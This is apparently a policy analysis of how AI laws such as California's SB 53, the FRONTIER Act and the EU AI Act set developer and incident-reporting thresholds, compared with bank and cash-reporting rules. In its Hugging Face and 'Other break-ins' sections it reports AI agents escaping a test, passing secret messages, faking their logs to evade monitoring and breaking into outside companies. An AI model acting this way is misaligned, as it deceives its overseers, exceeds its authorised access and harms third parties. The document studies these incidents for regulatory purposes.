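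Only developers above the line must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also review the framework every year, update the state on risks from internal use every three months (or on another reasonable schedule they set), and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents and must not retaliate against whistleblowers.

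The California Legislature requires the Department of Technology to consider in its yearly review whether the definition of a large frontier developer still fits "well-resourced frontier developers". The revenue line is therefore meant as a proxy for a developer's resources.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill keeps the compute line of 10^26 operations and adds two higher classes. Its revenue and spending figures include a company's affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months.

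| Class | Gross revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

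A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher class. The revenue line of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's line, so the spending test will usually matter more. The June draft that preceded the bill had only a revenue test, set at $500 million a year, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

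The spending test has two odd features. It counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer slightly above $1 billion could eventually avoid the yearly audit by cutting its safety budget. The bill also defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another company "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that a developer owns directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

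The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending lines but not lower them. The official would have to aim to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. Raising a line can remove false positives, but it can't bring in a developer the line missed. The official would also have to consider improvements in training methods, which are usually a reason to lower a compute line.

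As of late November 2026, the bill had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described a clause that would stop states from imposing similar duties, and listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not been released. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

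A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies its revenue test to the AI system itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. An unreleased model has earned nothing, so the bill would not cover it, however capable it was.

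### A laboratory and an established firm

Two more invented companies, Hazel and Rowan, each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the models score the same on every test. Each company spent $4 billion on AI over the last three years, including $2 billion last year. Hazel is a laboratory that lives on investors' money and had $30 million in revenue over those three years. Rowan is a software company that takes in $2 billion every year. (Real companies would make a better test, but few developers publish both their revenue and their compute.)

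| Rule | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer: basic report on each model, incident reports | Large frontier developer: also a safety framework, risk summaries and penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier developer: model reports and incident reports, with daily penalties for violations | Large frontier developer: also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
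| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Covered |

Hazel has just spent $4 billion, so it can afford a safety framework as easily as Rowan can. SB 53 targets well-resourced developers, which makes Hazel a false negative. Hazel must still report incidents to California, but the statute imposes no civil penalty if it fails to.

Hazel's spending is four times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, but its revenue is $20 million below the revenue threshold. Without the revenue test, Hazel and Rowan would have the same duties under the Act.

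One argument for the revenue test is that a company with few sales often has few users, so its model can do less harm. But a developer can also give a model away to millions of people, and some of the dangers that SB 53 covers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, don't require any customers.

The two laws can also disagree in the other direction. A retailer with $40 billion in yearly revenue that spent $200 million on AI, most of it on one model above the compute line, would be a large frontier developer in California but in the lowest class under the federal bill.

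### What happened with banks

American bank regulators have used a company-size line long enough for some of its errors to show. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, which required them to undergo stress tests, manage their cash more carefully and plan for their own orderly failure. In 2018 Congress raised the line for automatic coverage to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

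The line was meant to measure a bank's systemic importance, meaning the damage its failure would do to the rest of the financial system. Size is a reasonable guide to systemic importance. *The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Amy Lorenc and Jeffery Zhang, 2018) found that financial stress at larger banks does more harm to the economy. But the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research argued in 2017 that size alone was not enough to identify the important banks. International regulators use a score that combines size with a bank's complexity, its cross-border business, its links to other institutions and how hard its services would be to replace.

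The list of globally important banks allows a rough test of the $250 billion line. At the end of 2017, ten American-owned bank holding companies were above the line, including seven of the eight American banks on the list. That gives a sensitivity of 88 percent and a precision of 70 percent. The line missed State Street, which had about $238 billion in assets of its own but looked after trillions of dollars for other investors. It also caught U.S. Bancorp, PNC and Capital One, which were not on the list. Congress addressed the omission in the 2018 law by counting globally important banks as above the line, whatever their size. The percentages slightly overstate the line's accuracy, because size makes up a fifth of the score used to choose the banks on the list.

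The $250 billion line did worse in 2023. If it is meant to catch banks whose failure officials would treat as a systemic threat, it missed two that year. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March, and regulators closed it the next morning. That weekend the government decided that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and the smaller Signature Bank threatened the financial system, and protected all their depositors.

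The old $50 billion line might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, slow supervisors, and the lighter rules. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner. But the Federal Reserve could have applied stricter rules to banks that size and had chosen lighter ones, so officials' judgement failed as well as the line. A stress test might not have helped either, because the main 2022 scenario assumed low interest rates and the bank got into trouble when rates rose.

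Size thresholds can also lag behind a company's growth. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. AI companies can grow faster than that. Under SB 53, a developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $5 billion in one year does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. The federal bill would require monthly checks, but would give a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its framework.

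The 88 percent figure is weak evidence of how accurate a revenue line for AI companies would be. It comes from only eight banks, and a bank's assets are closely connected to the danger that regulators worry about, because a bigger bank usually owes more to depositors and other banks. An AI developer's revenue is not directly connected to the harm people could do by misusing its model. AI regulators also have no agreed list of dangerous developers to compare with the companies above the line.

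## Categories of reportable AI incident

Incident reports could help regulators build such a list, because they show whose models have gone wrong and how. But a developer has to report an event only if the law covers both the developer and the model, the event fits one of the law's categories, and the developer discovers it. The time allowed for reporting starts at discovery.

Serious incidents can go unreported at several stages, and the losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of serious incidents come from covered developers, half of those involve a covered model, a tenth of those fit a reportable category, and developers discover and report 90 percent of those. The share that reaches the regulator is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6 percent. Lowering the compute line to cover all of those developers' models would double the share to 7.2 percent. Keeping the old compute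 line but widening the categories until 80 percent of incidents fit would raise it to 28.8 percent. A legislature that wants more reports therefore needs to know at which stage most incidents are lost.

### California's four categories

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds. (A model's weights are the parameters that its developer adjusts in training.)

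| Kind of incident | Conditions | Easy to check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering: "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights | It "results in death or bodily injury" | Whether anyone died or was hurt | Whether the theft or tampering led to the injury |
| Catastrophe: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The number of casualties | Whether the risk was foreseeable and the model "materially" contributed |
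| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes "death or bodily injury" | Whether anyone died or was hurt | What counts as losing control |
| Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Very little | What counts as deception, what the evaluation was for, and how much the risk rose |

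A catastrophic risk must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Property damage includes damage to intangible property, but not a fall in a company's share price.

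Despite its high numerical thresholds, the catastrophe category is unclear about catastrophic risks that cause little harm. Suppose a terrorist used a model's advice to release a germ that could have killed thousands, but only three people fell ill. A lawyer could argue that any harm from such a risk is enough to require a report. The more natural reading is probably that the catastrophe itself has to happen, in which case the developer would not have to report the attack under this category.

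The legislature narrowed the bill by using physical injury as a proxy for the seriousness of theft and loss of control. The California Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limits some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes the same change as weakening the duty to report hacking.

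An injury is fairly easy to verify, but whether one occurs can depend on luck. Suppose two of Alder's AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) escape from a test through the same software flaw. One gets into a shop's network, and the shop loses a day's sales. The other gets into a hospital's network, and a patient is hurt when a machine stops. Alder made the same mistake both times, but only the hospital incident fits the loss-of-control category.

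The legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The shop incident reveals the same flaw as the hospital one, so it is a false negative by that aim. Treating the two incidents differently would make sense if the law existed to count injuries.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Of the categories in California's law, only deception can include a near miss. In a September article republished by KPBS, the Californian news organisation CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that come true. This description leaves out the deception category, and the omission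 matters for the Hugging Face case.

SB 53 defines the same term more broadly in its whistleblower section. There, theft of any foundation model's weights counts, even if it damages only property and however little compute the developer used. The section protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, so it could protect an engineer because she works to prevent a kind of incident that her employer wouldn't have to report.

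### Two California deadlines

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The developer must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can file before finishing its investigation because it can amend the report later.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, this shorter deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If an escaped model was about to disable a hospital's equipment, the loss-of-control category would not apply because nobody had been hurt yet. Unless the deception category applied, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone within 24 hours, even though the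 harm could still be prevented.

The number of days is a bright line, but deciding when a developer "discovered" an incident takes judgement. A developer might notice a strange log entry in May, realise in June that a model made it, and decide in July that the event meets the legal definition. The statute does not specify which of these starts the reporting period. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the law sets no minimum for how carefully the developer has to look. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so face fewer reporting deadlines.

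Two developers can also have different duties after identical incidents. If Birch's model injured the hospital patient, Birch would not have to report the injury, because Birch is not a frontier developer. Alder is a covered developer, but its small distilled student model is probably not a frontier model. If the student caused the injury, Alder would probably not have to report it either, because the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models.

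### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
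- serious harm to property or the environment

Only death is easy to check of these outcomes, and even then somebody has to decide whether the AI system led to it. The others depend on words like "serious", so the European definition is mostly a standard. It covers more than California's injury conditions because property damage can be enough, even far below $1 billion. But it generally requires a result, so a near miss would not count unless it infringed someone's rights.

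The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act, adds fixed deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them as 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company has 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms.

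The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of four outcomes doesn't include them. Companies that signed the Code have therefore accepted a clearer duty to report breaches than the Act imposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by monitoring press reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a way to report problems. California does not attach such a requirement to "discovering" an incident.

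### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that the New York bill would require reports of hacking even when it had only the potential to cause serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. If the definitions shared by the three state laws extend to incidents, New York will receive reports faster than California, but they will cover the same few kinds of event.

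The New York and Illinois laws did not yet apply in 2026. If their categories match California's, they would have produced the same answers had they been in effect.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with its own 72-hour deadline, could replace all three state duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the July text could leave developers with no duty to report incidents to either level of government. The bill doesn't tie its ban on state reporting rules to the survival of the federal ones, so the ban could remain even if a court struck down the federal duty.

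### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack began in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, AI agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently to do better on the test. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) adds that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

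Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a California Assembly committee hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law has several thresholds, and Mission Local's account doesn't record which one he meant.

He could have meant the compute threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the models in the attack were above that threshold. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

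He could also have meant the incident categories. Nobody reported a death or an injury, which rules out the categories for loss of control and theft of weights, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The attack comes much closer to fitting the remaining category, deception, because agents that fake their own logs are plausibly deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring.

SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion is narrower than Mission Local implies when it describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but it was testing whether the agents could hack, and there is no indication that it was testing whether they would deceive OpenAI. On a plain reading, the exclusion doesn't apply.

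The remaining condition is that the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents hid their activity, escaped their developer's control and attacked an outside company without human direction. SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control among the sources of catastrophic risk, so there is a reasonable case that the condition was met. Cal OES could answer that breaking into one technology company is far from killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. Either answer requires judging how much the risk rose. So if the models were above the compute line, Snow's "threshold" was a standard that another official might have applied differently.

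McCandlish's claim that the 10^26 line alone left the attack unregulated is therefore doubtful. A lower line could have brought the models under the law, but the event would still have had to fit the deception category. Official support for his claim would most likely appear in California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, but accounts of it by CalMatters, by Random Lengths News and by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* mention no finding that compute was the only obstacle. They do describe proposals to expand incident reporting, which would hardly be necessary if the compute line were the only obstacle.

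State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 required reporting of events that only raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, which fits the attack well. But it also relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. If the models were below the compute threshold, it would probably have missed the attack too.

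The date of discovery would also have been hard to settle. If the 15 days started with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, California's deadline would have been 5 August. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May, and if that counted as discovery, the deadline would have passed before the attack began. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, covered only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated the problem, so their report could not establish the date of discovery.

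### The same attack in Europe

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. That is consistent with a duty to report, although a cautious company might have told the regulator even without one.

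OpenAI meets the developer requirement because it provides models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. It also signed the Code of Practice, and an attack on another company's servers fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 21 July, the five-day deadline would have been 26 July. Without the Code, somebody would have to show that the attack led to one of the Act's four results. Hugging Face may have suffered serious harm to property, or the intruders may have reached personal data that EU law protects, but both would depend on details of the damage.

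The Act's text suggests several ways a similar attack could escape the duty. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the attackers as OpenAI's internal agents, but an internal agent can run on a model that the public also uses. If every agent in a future attack ran on an unreleased model, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission might reply that the duties of a systemic-risk provider begin during development. An attack could also escape the duty if the developer had declined to sign the Code, or if its agents broke into a system and left without causing serious harm.

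GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after a report, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. As a result, one developer may repeat another's incident even though the AI Office already knows about it.

### Other break-ins of 2026

Several other companies disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks. The table applies the California and EU rules to four of these incidents and to one failed attempt. Results without a cited source are readings of the legal text that no court or regulator has confirmed. The EU column assumes that the Act covers the models involved.

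| Incident | How it became public | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Probably reportable under the Code if the breaches were serious |
| Meta's Muse broke into a company during a test by the security firm Irregular | Disclosed on 5 August; Meta blamed a misconfiguration | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Unclear; Meta refused to sign the Code, so the breach must have led to one of the Act's four results |
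| Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking ability | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | Probably not reportable, as no injury or deception is known | Depends on whether the breaches were "serious" |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in early September | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Probably reportable under the Code if the breach was serious |
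| Unidentified agents tried to hack a Canadian government website | The research lab Transluce described it on 28 September | No known developer to report it | No known developer to report it |

SB 53 appears to cover none of the four successful break-ins, but the European rules treat them differently from one another. Claude and Muse both broke into outside organisations during evaluations, but Anthropic signed the Code and Meta did not. Whether a company signed a voluntary document in 2025 is a poor guide to how dangerous its model was in 2026.

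If Cal OES accepted the argument about faked logs, California would treat the incidents unequally too. The attack on Hugging Face would be reportable as deception, but Claude's break-ins at three organisations would not be, unless Claude had also deceived Anthropic. The deception category depends on whether the model hid what it was doing from its developer, and only indirectly on how much damage it did to outsiders.

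The word "serious" is vague enough that officials could disagree about whether it covers Gemini's intrusions. Gemini guessed passwords at one company and found passwords and credentials for the other two in a public repository. One official might call this serious because a model entered three companies' systems without permission, while another might call it minor because an ordinary criminal could have used the same passwords.

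The Canadian case did not reach any of the four gates, because a regulator could not tell which company had a duty to report without knowing whose agents were involved. Transluce said it did not "confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. One of Kara's recommendations is to identify agents more reliably.

Some future incidents may involve no covered developer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider a June demonstration at the University of Toronto more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between devices, that could change its strategy as it spread. A criminal who built one could use a model from a developer below every compute line, and that developer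 might never learn of it. Matias and Zhang add that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloads were of agents meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. An attack with a small open model would not count as a critical safety incident, because all four categories concern frontier models.

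These incidents are a hand-picked sample, so the proportion that a law covers is not its error rate. Companies, journalists or researchers made them public, and most are break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing. A rule that performs badly on these cases might do better on others, such as injuries caused by a released product.

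### A shorter deadline and wider categories

Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked state agencies how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. In response, the state's Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, with Cal OES and outside experts. CalMatters reports that it recommends wider incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law.

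Shortening the deadline to 48 hours would not make more kinds of incident reportable, so under the present definitions Anthropic would still have had nothing to report about the three organisations. If wider categories covered such an incident, the shorter deadline could help Cal OES warn other companies while an attack was still going on. It would also give a developer less time to find out what had happened, so being able to correct a report would matter more.

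The news accounts don't give the wording of the wider categories, and the number of errors will depend on that wording. Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals to Newsom in October. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), both companies support reporting cases where a model gets around its safeguards or acts beyond the authority it was given. That would cover all the successful break-ins in the table, if the law also covered the models. Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

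Wide categories could bury the serious reports. A category for systems that act beyond their authority would cover both a coding assistant that deletes a file it was told to leave alone and an agent that takes over a stranger's server. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the 141,000 runs Anthropic reviewed contained a small overstep. The company would have had to send about 1,400 reports, and an official would have had to find the three breached organisations among them. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

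A narrower bright-line rule could avoid many of those reports. The law could require a report whenever a model gains access to a computer system without the owner's permission. A developer could usually check this with the owner, without estimating how much catastrophic risk had risen. The rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the four successful break-ins in the table, but not the deleted file. It would miss the attempt in Canada. It would also miss a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's own network, so California would still need its deception category.

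Legislators could also ask for different amounts of detail for different incidents. A developer might send a full report on a break-in within 48 hours and list minor oversteps in a quarterly summary. The EU's Code already varies its deadlines with severity. But the developer would have to sort the incidents first, and if it misjudged a serious one, it could report it only in the quarterly summary.

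Kara also suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. These may have become more necessary in November, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to decide that an event falls outside the definition, and this is easier where the wording requires judgement.

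No official count of reports under SB 53 appears to exist yet. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymised and combined information. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may learn how many incidents Cal OES reviewed but be unable to check how it classified them.

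## Error rates of reporting rules in finance, data protection and medicine

Until Cal OES publishes its first summary, the best evidence on how reporting rules go wrong comes from older systems. American banks, British companies that lose personal data, listed companies and makers of medical devices have had to report problems to the authorities for years, and auditors or researchers have checked some of the results. None of these checks gives a full error rate covering both false alarms and misses, and some show only how often anyone opened a report.

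### Two duties for the same bank

US banks must follow both a rule and a standard when reporting transactions. Under the rule, a bank must file a currency transaction report if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the customer's business is ordinary, unless the bank has claimed one of a few exemptions. Under the standard, it must file a suspicious activity report if it suspects that a transaction involves money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. Banks send both reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets investigators search its database.

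*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examines the cash rule in detail. The suspicion duty combines a standard with a threshold, since banks generally have to report only suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, as GAO noted in an earlier review. In the table, the volumes and the origins of investigations come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the last row is from the IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, which has its own criminal investigators.

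| | Cash report | Suspicion report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | The bank's suspicion, generally about $5,000 or more |
| Filed in fiscal 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| Filed in fiscal 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of new IRS criminal investigations that began with one, 2025 | About 1% | About 10% |
| Share of new IRS criminal investigations whose main subject had one, 2025 | 67% | Nearly 80% |

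Per report filed that year, suspicion reports led to more than 40 times as many IRS investigations as cash reports did. The comparison is rough, because a report can lead to an investigation years after the bank files it. Still, a bank's judgement seems to identify promising leads far better than the amount of cash does, presumably because a bank that suspects a customer knows more than the size of the deposit.

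Investigators mostly use cash reports as an archive. Once they have a suspect, they search the reports for the name to find accounts and cash movements they didn't know about. GAO surveyed the 327 law-enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60 percent replied. It estimated that 96 percent of agencies had used cash reports in the previous three years and 91 percent thought them important, but that 64 percent could have worked about as efficiently with suspicion reports instead. Few agencies track what the reports lead to. GAO found that the Justice Department's first yearly statistics on the subject left out two agencies that do track some uses.

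### What an unopened report proves

Banks, casinos and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law-enforcement agencies opened 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's portal during those years. Older reports had more time to be opened, but agencies had opened only 7.6 percent of the 2014 reports by 2023. GAO's audit gives no comparable figure for suspicious activity reports, so we can't tell from access rates which reporting duty works better.

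Investigators may never open a report that describes a real crime, and they may open one about an honest shopkeeper, so the 5.4 percent figure does not measure the rule's precision. The access records are also unreliable. An investigator can download 5,000 reports in one batch without reading any of them, or read a report's main details on a results screen without the system recording it.

Whether agencies access a report can have little to do with its value. In 2023, they accessed 52 percent of the reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3 percent of those that named one to five. A report with more names is more likely to match a search, and some officials told GAO that these long reports tend to produce false matches.

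Cash reports may also be useful in a way that access rates don't measure. Officials told GAO that criminals become easier to catch in other ways when they change how they move money to avoid the reports.

Most cash reports probably describe lawful business, as officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO. If the rule is meant to detect crime, its precision must therefore be low, though nobody has measured it. But the statute requires reports that are "highly useful" to investigators, and a record of a lawful payment can be useful when it reveals a suspect's bank account.

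The cost of the false alarms is also in dispute. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 for each cash report, while some banks and credit unions told GAO that the cost was between $10 and $81. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be between about $73 million and $1.7 billion. The earlier formula for placing a line uses the harm of a false alarm as an input, and after half a century of filing, estimates of that harm still differ by a factor of 24.

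Raising the reporting threshold would reduce the number of reports much more than it would improve their average usefulness. A $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65 percent in 2023. But agencies did not access large reports much more often than small ones. They accessed 3.4 percent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of smaller ones. The IRS, which opposes a higher threshold, says nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025 had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000. Some of those subjects may also have had larger reports, so the figure doesn't show that the IRS would have lost half its cases. Together, these numbers suggest that the size of a cash payment is a weak guide to whether investigators will want to see the report.

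The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. Congress ordered a review by January 2022, but the Treasury had not published one as of July 2024. California's yearly review of its compute threshold could likewise produce no result.

Nobody knows what share of money laundering either duty catches because, as Nershi (2025) points out in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, there is no credible estimate of how much laundering there is. Institutions also apply the suspicion standard differently. Swiss institutions file only after a thorough investigation, while American ones often file on a first impression. Gao et al. (2022), who studied banks' incentives, raise the possibility that some banks adapt their reporting to attract certain customers.

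AI regulators won't have FinCEN's problem of too many reports for some time. About 335,000 institutions and other filers report to FinCEN, but so few companies train frontier models that an official could read every report they sent. Self-interest could be a bigger problem than it is for FinCEN, because developers report on themselves, whereas banks report on their customers.

### Deposits of $9,900

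People can avoid a public reporting threshold by staying just under it. Somebody with $30,000 in cash can deposit $9,900 on each of three days and the remaining $300 on the fourth without triggering a cash report. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime even if the money was legally obtained. Banks therefore have to look for it and report suspected cases, so the bright-line rule depends on a judgement-based one to limit evasion. According to GAO, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities every year from 2019 to 2023. Nobody has established how many of these were actually structuring, and the deposits of a café that usually takes in $9,000 a day could look much the same.

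The best count of mistakes comes from cases in which the IRS seized the money. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, examined seizures from fiscal 2012 to 2015. The auditors reported an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26 of 278 structuring cases and found no evidence of either in the other 252, or 91 percent, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*. ABA Banking Journal (2017), a trade publication, divides those 252 cases into lawful money with no tax violation (83 percent of all the cases) and lawful money with a tax violation (7.5 percent).

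The IRS's seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that measure its precision in these cases was about 9 percent. If the target is structuring itself, the precision could be much higher, because a shopkeeper with lawful income may still have split the deposits on purpose. Even then, it was probably not perfect. In 54 investigations the owners gave the IRS a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. The government kept $17.1 million from 231 cases with lawful money. In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop making such seizures except in exceptional circumstances.

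These percentages are for seizures, which investigators chose from a much larger number of suspicious patterns. They can't be applied to all 900,000 reports a year.

Nershi provides better evidence that a threshold changes behaviour. Under international standards, cryptocurrency exchanges should check a customer's identity for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros and above, but some countries require checks on everyone. Nershi collected 150 million trades from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months of 2020 and looked for "bunching", an unusually large number of trades just under the threshold. Bunching appeared on exchanges in countries that used the threshold, but not where exchanges had to check every customer or in countries that had signed up to the standards but not yet adopted them. After the British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold, the share of trades $10 and $50 below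 it rose there but not on unregulated exchanges. The bunching shows that customers avoided the checks, but not that they were committing crimes, because some may simply have wanted privacy.

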